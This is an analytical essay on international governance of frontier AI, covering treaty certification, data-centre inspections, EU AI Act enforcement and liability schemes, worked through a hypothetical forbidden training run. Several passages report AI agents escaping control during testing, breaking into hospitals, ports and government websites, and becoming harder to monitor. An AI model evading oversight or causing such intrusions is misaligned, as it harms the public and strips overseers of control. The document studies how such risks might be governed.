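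The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has exploration contracts through subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga. Both countries could offer access to areas of seabed that the Authority reserves for developing countries. The relationship gave Nauru a reason to promote the company's interests. In 2021, Nauru invoked a clause requiring the Authority to finish its mining rules within two years. The rules were still incomplete when the deadline passed in 2023.

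### The Metals Company's American permit

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for mining the international seabed. The Metals Company soon applied to the United States through a new American subsidiary, because a 1980 US law gives such permits only to US citizens and companies. The United States has never joined the Law of the Sea convention. Alberts and Alegría report that it regards seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas, and that the International Seabed Authority, the European Commission and some Chinese authorities dispute this view.

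The American regulator, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), changed its rules on 21 January 2026 so that a company could apply for exploration and mining together. The Metals Company's subsidiary filed its new application the next day. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that the company increased the area it wanted to mine from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres. Parts of this area are also covered by the Nauru and Tonga subsidiaries' contracts, so the company has not had to find new seabed to come under another state's supervision.

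NOAA was due to decide by mid-December 2026 whether to certify the application, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Certification means the company has shown it has the money, technology and plans to proceed, but it is not a permit. NOAA would then prepare an environmental impact statement and invite more public comments, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026).

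A senior NOAA official, Erik Noble, nonetheless told an industry conference that the agency would issue its first mining permit within twelve months. Van Dyke, a commentator who supports the industry, reports the promise in *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*. Noble also described helping commerce as part of the agency's job. A regulator that announces a permit before completing the environmental review is poorly placed to convince other countries that it is supervising the company independently.

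American courts may provide some scrutiny. On 30 September two conservation groups sued NOAA for certifying another of the company's applications, which covers only exploration. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) says the agency released none of the relevant documents for public review. However, the lawsuit concerns American procedure and cannot settle whether international law allows the United States to issue the permits.

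If the American subsidiary started mining and caused serious damage, several states might be held responsible. Territory would not determine which ones, because the seabed belongs to no state. The subsidiary is registered in the United States, which issued the permit but is not bound by the convention. Its parent company is Canadian, and Canada is bound. The convention makes members responsible for ensuring that companies controlled by their nationals follow its rules, so other states could argue that Canada must restrain the parent. Nauru and Tonga could say that they sponsored different subsidiaries. But if the parent used those subsidiaries' data or staff for the American project, it would be fair to ask what Nauru and Tonga had done about it.

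An AI developer could make a similar move by setting up a subsidiary in a country outside the treaty and renting a data centre there. A rule that made the host state responsible would not help, because the treaty would not bind that state. State A would need to forbid its companies to carry out unlicensed runs abroad, including through subsidiaries they control.

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members. Members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members by 1990 and exports to them from 1993, as McDonald describes, and later restrictions covered products such as refrigerators. Trager and colleagues propose something similar for AI, in which members would refuse goods that rely on AI from countries whose regulation falls short. This could deter a small country from using weak regulation to attract a developer. It would be much harder to use against the United States, because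 members would cut themselves off from most of the leading developers.

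## Whether to examine the state, the company or both

If treaty members refuse to trade with countries whose AI regulation falls short, as Trager and colleagues propose, somebody has to decide which countries those are. A committee could look only at a state's laws and its regulator. It could send inspectors into Company X's data centre but still hold State A responsible for what they find. Or it could question and penalise Company X itself. The choice affects more than whom the committee writes to:

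| Design | Evidence comes from | Gets a hearing | Can be at fault | Bears the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying the state's regulation | The state, mainly its regulator | The state | The state | The state, and companies that trade from it |
| Inspecting company sites | The state and international inspectors | The state | The state | The state |
| Acting on the company | The company | The company | The company | The company |

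### Audits of aviation and banking regulators

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member countries, sets minimum standards for air safety. Its auditors examine how a government oversees aviation, not how each airline flies. According to Trager and colleagues, the audits cover five areas of regulation, such as aviation law, and three of implementation, such as licensing. ICAO publishes the results, and its auditors can raise a "significant safety concern" if a government may be unable to oversee its airlines or airports properly.

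ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, so the pressure comes from other governments. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses foreign regulators itself and can restrict a country's airlines if the regulator falls below ICAO's standards. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico. Mexican airlines could keep their existing US routes but could not add new ones until September 2023, although the FAA had assessed the Mexican regulator rather than the airlines.

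The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering. Its reviewers check a country's laws and judge whether they work, using 11 desired outcomes. Countries with weak controls go on a grey list or, in the worst cases, a black list. Pakistan was on the grey list from June 2018 to October 2022 and had to complete 34 actions to leave it. Foreign banks tend to be more cautious with customers from listed countries, so the listing probably hurt honest Pakistani businesses too.

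A country can stay off the grey list even if one of its banks behaves very badly. Between 2007 and 2015, about €200 billion from foreign customers, much of it suspicious, passed through the Estonian branch of Denmark's Danske Bank. Neither Denmark nor Estonia went on the list. The bank pleaded guilty in the United States in 2022 and agreed to forfeit about $2 billion.

### Certifying a state's AI regulation

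Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would "certify state jurisdictions (not firms or AI projects)". In jurisdictional certification, an international body judges whether a state's regulation of its companies meets agreed standards. To be certified, a state would need to write the standards into its law and show that it could reliably enforce them.

The standards might require licences for large models, for the companies that train them and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The data-centre licence would be particularly useful against a company like Company X, because data-centre operators would have to account for their chips, report customers training frontier models and refuse computing power to unlicensed projects.

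Members could stop selling chips to uncertified countries as well as refusing their AI products. Trager and colleagues suggest making these restrictions a condition of certification, so every member would have to write them into its own law. Treaty members ordinarily need the political will to punish a violator, and each would prefer that another bear the burden. Under this rule the punishment would be automatic, and members would have to act together to prevent it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a major market left, other countries might follow.

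*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) relies more heavily on controlling chip exports. Under a proposed Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states whose regulation an international agency had found compliant. The agreement is modelled on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, under which states that do not accept inspections face restrictions on nuclear imports. Chips suit this approach because developers need each new generation to keep up with their competitors and so cannot usefully stockpile older ones.

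Belfield's agency would also monitor companies and data centres and might eventually inspect them, so the proposal combines certification with inspection. Belfield describes this proposal and Trager and colleagues' plan as lying on a spectrum.

The threat of losing chips could work against a country that wants to attract foreign developers. Belfield expects the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent it. The threat would have much less effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the leading AI chips, and Belfield thinks China would probably stay outside the agency. Certification would therefore be weakest against the two most important host states.

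### One bad run under a good law

In variant 1, Company X hid the true size of its run from a regulator with a good law. Suppose the regulator handles 40 large runs a year, and visiting auditors recheck four at random. They have a one-in-ten chance of choosing Company X's run, and its forged logs might satisfy them anyway. The committee would probably renew State A's certificate. That decision could well be correct, because State A's regulation might meet the standard, but it would provide no evidence about the run that worries State B.

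Supporters of certification can reply that catching Company X is the regulator's job, and that the audit should test whether the regulator can do it. Auditors could give the regulator a set of false declarations and see how many it detected. If the committee later learned of Company X's deception, it could reopen State A's case. This is a good reply if the treaty's main purpose is to improve regulation over time, but it is less reassuring if a single forbidden run could do serious damage.

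If the committee withdrew State A's certificate, Company X's three competitors there would lose chips and foreign customers because of a lie they did not tell. One argument for such measures is that they give honest companies a reason to demand a better regulator. But the competitors cannot inspect Company X's data centre, and in variant 1 the regulator may have done nothing wrong.

Chip suppliers could instead cut off only Company X. The committee could reserve broader measures for a state that would not fix its regulation, and even then it could start with limited ones. The FAA let Mexican airlines keep their existing routes, and treaty members could similarly block new chip orders from State A without interfering with chips already in use.

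### Inspecting a data centre while the state stays responsible

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) makes its inspection agreements with states, even where private companies own the reactors. The operator records its nuclear material, the state reports the figures, and inspectors check them with measurements, seals and cameras. If the figures do not match, the agency asks the state to explain. Its Board of Governors can tell the state to correct the problem and must report non-compliance to the UN Security Council.

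In 2004 the board faced a case rather like variant 1. South Korea admitted that scientists at a research institute had enriched a tiny amount of uranium four years earlier without declaring it, and said the government had not known. The board expressed serious concern, but noted that the quantities were small and that South Korea had cooperated, and made no formal finding of non-compliance. South Korea's excuse was weaker than State A's would be, because the institute was publicly funded.

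The board can report that the agency is unable to verify that no nuclear material has gone missing, even without proof that the state misused any. An AI committee would need the same option. Otherwise, State A could get a clean report because Company X forged its logs and nobody could establish the true figure.

The IAEA is also an awkward model because an AI treaty would need inspections in the United States and China more than in any other state. As Trager and colleagues point out, inspections under the non-proliferation treaty verify only the declarations of states without nuclear weapons. The United States and China accept inspections voluntarily, at sites they choose to offer.

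The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent because its inspection rules apply to every party. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons routinely visit private chemical plants, including American and Chinese ones. A party that suspects cheating can also request a challenge inspection anywhere on another party's territory, and the other party has no right to refuse. No state appears to have used this power.

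The timetable for challenge inspections would need to change for AI. A state gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive, and may then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site. In those five days, Company X's data centre could perform another 4.3 × 10^26 operations, and the company could delete its logs.

Inspectors would also need reliable measurements. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 technical methods of monitoring or controlling AI chips and concludes that those most needed for treaty verification are the least mature. Nvidia's H100 chip already counts its own operations, but the counters are meant for debugging and are not designed to resist a dishonest owner. Purpose-built meters would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Software can recognise AI training from signals such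 as power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it against companies that are trying to hide their training.

For now, inspectors in variant 1 would have to compare several records, including electricity readings, chip counters, network traffic and engineers' statements, because no single record would prove the size of the run. To mislead the inspectors, Company X would have to falsify all of them consistently, which is much harder than altering one log.

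If the evidence was good enough, the committee could find that the run had reached 3 × 10^27 operations. Its legal finding would still concern only State A and would depend on whether State A had promised a result or only reasonable efforts. The committee could ask State A to secure the model and prosecute Company X, but it could not do either itself.

### Could inspectors leak a company's secrets?

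AI companies and their governments would worry about what inspectors learned. Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to discover technological secrets. Industry can also block inspections. According to Belfield, the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets.

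The potential losses are large. At the chip prices assumed earlier, the computing for Company X's run cost about $1.7 billion. If an inspector leaked a training method ten times as efficient, a competitor could get the same result for about $170 million. Trager and colleagues also warn that hackers could steal the information an international body stored.

Inspections could be designed to reveal as little as possible. Inspectors need to know how many operations Company X performed, but not what it was training the model to do. Belfield suggests that they could check randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering with remote monitoring equipment. This equipment could report whether a chip was in use without revealing what it was computing.

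Another answer is to control how the information is handled afterwards. After the Gulf War revealed secret nuclear sites in Iraq, the IAEA began to use intelligence from its members. It made staff sign non-disclosure agreements, let only a few of them see the material and punished breaches of confidentiality. Trager and colleagues expect such precautions to help but not to persuade every state. Their main solution is certification itself, because State A's own regulator would inspect Company X and the international body would see much less.

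I find these answers persuasive for counting operations but less so for checking safety tests, where an inspector may have to understand how the model works. Secrecy rules can also protect too much. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state may protect sensitive information during a challenge inspection by covering equipment and logging off computers. Inspectors at a chemical plant can still take a sample, but they would learn very little from a data centre whose computers were logged off. An AI treaty would have to list records that State A could never withhold.

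### The European Commission's direct powers

A treaty body can also deal directly with a company. The International Seabed Authority, for example, can end a company's mining contract. For AI, the nearest working example is the European Union, whose member states have given the European Commission, the EU's executive, the power to investigate and fine companies without going through their home governments.

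Providers of general-purpose AI models have had duties under the EU's AI Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to them. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

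These powers rest on access to the European market. An American company must answer the Commission's questions if it offers its models in Europe, no matter where it trained them. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the Act might not cover Company X if the company kept its model for internal use.

The exemption also complicates how the Act applies to the incidents of summer 2026. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار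 الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Her position is easier to defend for a model that the company already sells in Europe than for one it has never released.

### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, began by asking them for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. In one set, the Office asked developers of advanced models about security, external testing and how they monitored models after release. Mondaq reports that in another set it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients. A request does not mean that the company has broken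 the law, but the Commission can fine a company that gives misleading answers.

On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

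Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still did not have the full picture. She said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She described a formal investigation as a possible next step. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have found a breach or imposed a fine under its new powers.

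Four months is not long for a new regulator, but the EU's record with online platforms suggests that penalties could take years. The Commission has enforced the Digital Services Act, which covers illegal and harmful content, since April 2023. It has made 20 preliminary findings of a breach and fined three companies a total of €870 million, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. It opened an investigation into financial scams on Facebook and Instagram in April 2024 and reached preliminary findings only on 3 December 2026. In that time, Company X's data centre could have completed about 27 runs the size of its forbidden one.

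The Commission told its critics that its decisions have to withstand a challenge in court. That is a fair reason to take time over a fine, but not to let a dangerous training run continue, so a treaty body with direct powers should be able to halt a run long before it decides on a penalty.

Direct powers do not solve the problem of evidence either. If Company X sent forged logs to State A's regulator, it could send the same logs to EU regulators. In November, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. Uuk reports that they asked the EU to develop the ability to check claims about computing and safety tests. Ansari finds no independent technical check on reported computing in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom.

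### Does a fine on the company excuse the state?

If an AI treaty gave its committee powers like the Commission's, the committee could fine Company X in variant 1 for its false declaration without deciding whether State A had been careful. The penalty would fall on the company that lied, and its competitors would keep their chips.

If the committee fined Company X and closed the case, State A could escape blame it deserved. Its regulator might never have looked at the electricity readings, yet that regulator would still be responsible for checking the next company. State A might even welcome direct enforcement, because it would no longer have to confront a developer that its army and ministries relied on.

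A finding against a company need not clear the state of responsibility. The ICJ accepted in the Bosnian genocide case that a state and individuals can both be responsible for the same events. A treaty could require the committee, whenever it penalises a company in State A, to review State A's supervision as well.

Political resistance is a bigger obstacle. In September 2025 the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in a competition case, and President Trump threatened a trade investigation in response. His administration resents the Commission's use of this power, so it is unlikely to give the same power to a worldwide committee.

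### A company's right to be heard

If the committee hears only State A, Company X cannot correct the record, which matters even to people with no sympathy for the company. State A would tell the committee that Company X had lied about the size of the run. Company X might answer that it gave officials the true figure and they encouraged it to go ahead. If that were true, the case would be variant 3. The company would have its own reasons to lie, but hearing it would give the committee two accounts to compare.

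European courts have already refused to enforce an international decision for lack of a hearing. In 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of suspected supporters of terrorism, and the EU froze his assets. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the freeze as it applied to him, because he had not seen the evidence against him or had a chance to answer it. The Security Council created an ombudsperson the following year to review requests for removal from the list. If an AI committee told its members to stop selling chips to Company X, the company could bring a similar challenge.

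Under the AI Act, the Commission must send a company its preliminary findings and let it respond before imposing a fine. Meta has the same opportunity in the case about scams, according to *Meta faces fines as EU accuses it of failing to protect Facebook* (2026). Before the Commission takes other measures against a model, the company normally has at least ten working days to comment, unless the matter is too urgent.

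A training run would usually be too urgent for the committee to hear the company first. In ten working days (two weeks), Company X's data centre could perform 1.2 × 10^27 operations, more than the treaty's threshold. State A should stop the run, and the committee should hear the company immediately afterwards.

Company X would need only the right to read the factual part of the committee's draft report, correct mistakes and submit its own records. It would not need to take part when the committee discussed State A's obligations. A rich company might still try to overwhelm a small secretariat with documents, so the committee should set a deadline and a page limit.

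### Separate findings on State A and Company X

A committee could combine the three designs. Inspectors would establish the size of the run, and Company X would have a chance to dispute the figure. The committee would then decide whether State A had kept its promise. In variant 1, it could make three findings:

- The run exceeded the treaty's limit by 2 × 10^27 operations.
- Company X misled State A's regulator.
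- State A's supervision was adequate, or it was not, for reasons that the committee would give.

The committee could then ask State A to penalise Company X and secure the model within 30 days. It could also ask other members to withhold new chips from the company until State A had done so. State A would keep its certificate in the meantime. If State A missed the deadline, the committee could suspend the certificate for that failure, without relying on Company X's deception.

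This would require more access than the United States or China has offered for AI. The committee might have to begin with audits of national regulators and add inspections of the largest data centres later. The IAEA also expanded in stages. According to Belfield, the agency's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and states did not agree on its inspection model until 13 years after it was founded.

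## Who pays when the state was diligent

If the committee found that State A had supervised Company X properly, State A would keep its certificate, but nobody in State B would receive any money. Suppose the forbidden run produced an AI agent that later broke into hospitals, ports and payment systems in State B and caused $10 billion of damage. White House officials put the worldwide damage from NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack in 2017, at about the same amount. Company X can pay $4 billion, so the victims will bear the other $6 billion unless the law makes someone else pay.

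### What a responsible state owes

A state that commits an internationally wrongful act must stop it if it is ongoing, and may have to give assurances that it will not happen again. The state must also make full reparation for material or moral damage under Article 31 of the *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). Restitution restores the earlier situation, for example by returning stolen data. Compensation covers financial loss. Satisfaction, such as a formal apology, is for harm that restitution and compensation cannot repair.

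Full reparation has no upper limit, but injured states often receive less than they claim or are paid late. In 1949 the ICJ ordered Albania to pay Britain £843,947 for the Corfu Channel incident, and Albania did not settle the debt until the 1990s. In 2022 the ICJ ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for wartime damage, although Congo had claimed more than $11 billion. State B might also receive less if its own carelessness made the damage worse.

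State A has none of these duties in variant 1 if it promised only reasonable efforts and made them, because it committed no wrongful act to stop or repair. It must still act once it discovers the model, since ignoring a known danger could itself be a breach.

Under an obligation of result, State A would owe compensation for any damage the breach caused, however careful it had been. A government that guarantees its companies' behaviour may therefore also have to cover what those companies owe foreign victims.

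### The Seabed Disputes Chamber's ruling on liability

A liability gap is a loss that nobody has to compensate, because the state was diligent and the company cannot or need not pay. The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) considered such gaps in its 2011 opinion on deep-sea mining. It concluded that a sponsoring state is liable only if the state failed in its own duties and that failure caused damage, and that the claimant must prove the causal link. The Chamber also rejected strict liability, which is liability without fault.

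The mining company bears the main liability, for the actual amount of the damage. If it pays in full, the sponsoring state owes nothing. The Chamber held that if the company cannot pay, neither the convention nor customary law requires a diligent sponsor to cover the rest, as some governments had argued it should. It suggested that the International Seabed Authority consider setting up a trust fund for damage that nobody else had to cover.

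Victims can also go unpaid when the state was careless. Suppose State A's regulator never looked at the electricity readings, but Company X had forged records good enough to satisfy any competent inspector. State A's carelessness made no difference, so under the Chamber's reasoning it would owe no compensation. In the Bosnian genocide case, the ICJ similarly awarded Bosnia no money for Serbia's failure to prevent genocide, because Bosnia had not shown that Serbia could have averted it. State B would likewise have to prove what a better regulator would have discovered.

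The Chamber was interpreting a convention that expressly exempts a sponsor that has taken "all necessary and appropriate measures". The drafters of an AI treaty could write a different rule.

### Suing the developer

The victims' most obvious defendant is Company X. In the United States, a negligence claim generally requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury and a causal connection between the failure and the injury (Keith 2026, *Panel*).

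A hospital in State B would first have to choose a court. If it sued at home and won, it might need a court in State A to enforce the judgment against Company X's assets. If it sued in State A, the court might decline to hear the case on the ground that it belonged in State B. After a gas leak in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, India sued the American parent company, Union Carbide, in New York. The court decided in 1986 that the case belonged in India. Union Carbide settled in 1989 for $470 million, although India had claimed more than $3 billion. Victims of an AI agent would have a better argument for staying in American courts if the developer had built and tested the agent there.

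The hospital usually could not sue State A in State B's courts, because states are generally immune from foreign lawsuits over their acts as regulators. It would have to persuade its own government to bring an international claim. State B would then have to prove that State A had not taken enough care, so the claim would fail if State A had been diligent.

To win against Company X, the hospital must connect the company to the agent. Since January 2026, California law has barred a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But Srinivasan (2026) points out in *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems* that one company's agent can pass part of a task to another company's agent, which may call on a third. The law does not settle which of the three companies is liable, and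 the victim may have no record of what each agent did.

Proving carelessness may be easier, because American courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as powerful evidence of negligence (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024). Company X's false declaration to the regulator would therefore help the hospital, and a committee's finding about the size of the run could too. The hospital would still have to show that the agent's behaviour was foreseeable and that Company X's carelessness led to the damage.

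Some losses would be hard to recover even then. Negligence law mainly covers injury and property damage, and courts often refuse claims for purely financial loss. If the agent closed a port for a week, the port might recover the cost of its damaged computers, but a factory that ran out of parts might recover nothing.

Under strict liability, the hospital would not have to prove carelessness. In the Los Angeles Times article *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*, Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared developers to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. In much of the United States, the owner of an escaped tiger is liable even if the cage had an excellent lock, because keeping wild animals counts as abnormally dangerous. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably join that category, but note that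 courts are reluctant to extend it.

European consumers have a somewhat easier route to compensation. EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised product liability directive that treats software as a product and does not require proof of negligence. The directive protects individuals, not companies or governments. It applies only if the developer has put the product on the market, so it probably would not cover an agent that escaped during an internal test.

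### The lawsuits of 2026

Several claimants have sued OpenAI over its agents' intrusions, but their lawsuits are designed more to change the company's behaviour than to compensate foreigners. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, is suing under California's computer-fraud and unfair-competition laws, according to the National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. Florida's attorney general wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models unless a third party approves the safeguards.

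California sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the complaint mentions the Australian government websites and says OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. California wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, plus any profits OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct. If the court counted 80 violations, the two named OpenAI companies could together owe up to $400,000 in penalties, but it could count many more. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

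Congress might make developers easier to sue. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed an AI Agent Accountability Act, under which companies that build or run agents could face civil and criminal liability for hacking. One large provider's contracts make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Such a contract would not bind a hospital that never signed it, but the provider could use it to recover the cost from a customer with much less money.

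Criminal law is less useful to victims. Even a failure-to-prevent offence like the one Australia is considering would punish a careless company without necessarily compensating anyone.

### Compulsory insurance and industry funds

Treaties on nuclear accidents and oil spills spare victims much of this litigation. They make one party, the reactor operator or the tanker owner, liable without proof of negligence. That party must carry insurance, and in return its liability normally has a limit. Further money comes from governments or the industry:

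| Scheme | Operator or insurer | Further money | Total available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: Paris Convention and Brussels supplement | At least €700 million | €500 million from the reactor's host state, then €300 million from all members | At least €1.5 billion |
| Oil tankers: 1992 conventions and 2003 supplementary fund | Up to about $125 million | Funds paid for by companies that receive oil by sea | About $1 billion |
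| Nuclear: US Price-Anderson Act | $500 million of insurance | Contributions from all reactor owners | About $16 billion |

The American nuclear scheme began in 1957 because companies were reluctant to build reactors without protection from ruinous claims. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) recounts that private insurance covered only $50–65 million and the federal government guaranteed a further layer. Congress later replaced most of the government's guarantee with industry contributions. Experts at the panel Keith reported on discussed a similar insurance requirement for AI.

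Even under a strict law, the liable company may not have enough money to pay. Japan held the owner of the Fukushima nuclear plant liable without limit for the 2011 disaster, but had required only ¥120 billion of insurance or other security. Compensation has exceeded ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times the required security. The government created a body to advance the money, and the plant's owner and other nuclear companies are repaying it over many years.

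Tran compares these schemes with other ways of paying victims, including the no-fault funds for people injured by COVID-19 vaccines, but does not recommend a particular design for AI. The main difficulty is deciding which company should be liable. A nuclear plant has an identifiable operator, whereas an AI model may pass through a developer, a company that adapts it and a business that uses it. Small firms at the end of that chain could not pay for a disaster. If the scheme covered only frontier models, the developer would be the natural choice, since it trained the model and probably has the most money. But a developer could reasonably object to paying for harm caused by a customer who had deliberately removed the model's safeguards.

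The scheme would also need to define an AI incident and settle which courts hear claims. Nuclear treaties usually send claims to courts in the country where the accident happened, but an AI incident might begin in a data centre in State A and do all its damage in State B. A court in State B would be more convenient for the victims, but State A would need to agree in advance to enforce that court's judgments.

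Compulsory insurance could leave victims unpaid in variant 1. If State A made insurance a condition of each training permit, no policy would cover Company X's unlicensed run. Even a general policy might not help, because insurers often refuse to pay customers who lied to them. The treaty should make the insurer pay the victims first and then recover the money from Company X. A tanker's insurer can refuse to pay if the owner caused the spill by wilful misconduct, but the oil fund then compensates the victims.

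### When a state pays without being at fault

States have sometimes agreed to pay for damage without a finding that they were careless, as Canada did for damage from the private smelter at Trail. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a launching state is absolutely liable for damage that its space objects cause on the ground. When a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million under the convention and other rules, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million.

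The International Law Commission observed in its commentary to the *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) that governments had accepted state liability "essentially in the case of outer space activities". The principles instead place the main liability on the operator of a hazardous activity, without proof of fault, and allow that liability to be limited. If the operator cannot pay, industry or state funds should provide more. Under Principle 4, the state where the activity took place should also ensure that additional money is available if these sources are insufficient.

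The principles are meant to protect victims like the hospital's patients and staff. An accident can happen even when a state has met all its duties of prevention, and the International Law Commission considered it important that innocent victims should not have to bear the loss. But the principles are not binding, and like the Commission's 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm, they cover only harm through physical consequences. They also concern activities that international law does not prohibit, so State A could argue that they do not apply to a run banned by treaty.

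### Who bears the missing $6 billion

Assume a court has found Company X liable and collected all $4 billion. The next table applies each model separately. The insurance policy would add $2 billion to the company's own money, and the industry fund would collect $300 million from each of 11 other frontier developers after a disaster.

| Model | Who contributes to the missing $6 billion | Left to the victims |
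|---|---|---|
| Seabed Disputes Chamber's rule | Nobody | $6 billion |
| Strict liability without insurance | Nobody | $6 billion |
| Strict liability with insurance | The insurer: $2 billion | $4 billion |
| Industry fund | Other developers: $3.3 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Backup state liability | State A: $6 billion | Nothing |
| The 2006 principles | Insurance or a fund, if available; State A should arrange the rest | Nothing to $6 billion |

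A limit on liability could leave the victims worse off than ordinary negligence law. If State A copied the minimum amounts in the Paris and Brussels conventions, only €1.5 billion would be available in total. At $1.15 to the euro, that is about $1.7 billion, less than half of what Company X could pay by itself. An AI treaty should therefore set the limit well above the company's insurance, or have no limit for a company that deceives its regulator.

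If the schemes were combined, Company X, its insurer and the other developers would contribute $9.3 billion, leaving State A to pay $0.7 billion. If State A has 50 million people, that is $14 per person instead of $120.

The insurance might be affordable. If an insurer expected to pay the full $2 billion once in a hundred years, the premium would have to be at least $20 million a year, a little over 1 per cent of what Company X spent on computing for its run. But nobody has enough experience of AI disasters to know whether that estimate is right. Tran notes that insurers have begun to cover losses from chatbot errors, which are much smaller and easier to price.

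Making other developers pay into a fund for Company X's lie is easier to defend than cutting off their chips, though it may seem just as unfair, because their contributions would have a known maximum and every developer's victims would have the same protection. The fund would also give developers a financial reason to report suspicions about one another.

### Harm that money cannot repair

Compensation cannot bring back patients who died when their hospital lost power, and a fund is no use if a disaster destroys the courts and banks that would distribute it. Liability is also a weak deterrent when the damages from such a disaster would be far more than the company could pay.

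Suppose Company X can lose at most $4 billion and has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but the company's expected bill is only $40 million. A precaution that removed the risk for $60 million would be worth buying for society but not for Company X. If the potential damage were $1 trillion, the expected damage would be $10 billion, but the company's expected bill would still be $40 million. For this reason, van der Merwe and colleagues prefer regulation to lawsuits if governments must choose between them.

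Insurance can correct only part of the problem, because policies have limits too. But most incidents will probably be far smaller than a trillion-dollar disaster, and insurance could compensate their victims. An insurer that stands to lose $2 billion also has a reason to demand safety tests before it issues a policy, and those tests could support an understaffed regulator.

### Would backup liability keep states out?

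A government might refuse to join a treaty that could make it liable without limit for a private company's deception. The United States doubts that it has even a general duty of due diligence in cyberspace, so it would be unlikely to welcome liability for damage it had taken every reasonable step to prevent. Tran objects that public money would cover the losses while private companies kept the profits. Companies might also take more risks if they knew the state would pay.

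About a hundred states, including the United States, Russia and China, have accepted such terms by joining the Space Liability Convention. But the bills under it have been tiny compared with $6 billion, and governments carried out most launches when they negotiated it. States have not always accepted treaties that put liability only on private operators either. The Council of Europe opened a convention on damage from dangerous activities in 1993, and no state ever ratified it.

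Without any compensation scheme, foreign victims may receive nothing. The Soviet Union belonged to neither of the main nuclear liability treaties when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and it paid no compensation to other countries.

A capped state contribution is the most realistic compromise. The American rules for private rocket launches are a model. A company must insure against claims from outsiders, up to $500 million, and the government may then cover a further amount if Congress provides the money. State A could similarly require its developers to buy insurance, charge them a fee for the public guarantee and promise no more than, say, $1 billion per incident. That would cover the last $0.7 billion in the worked example.
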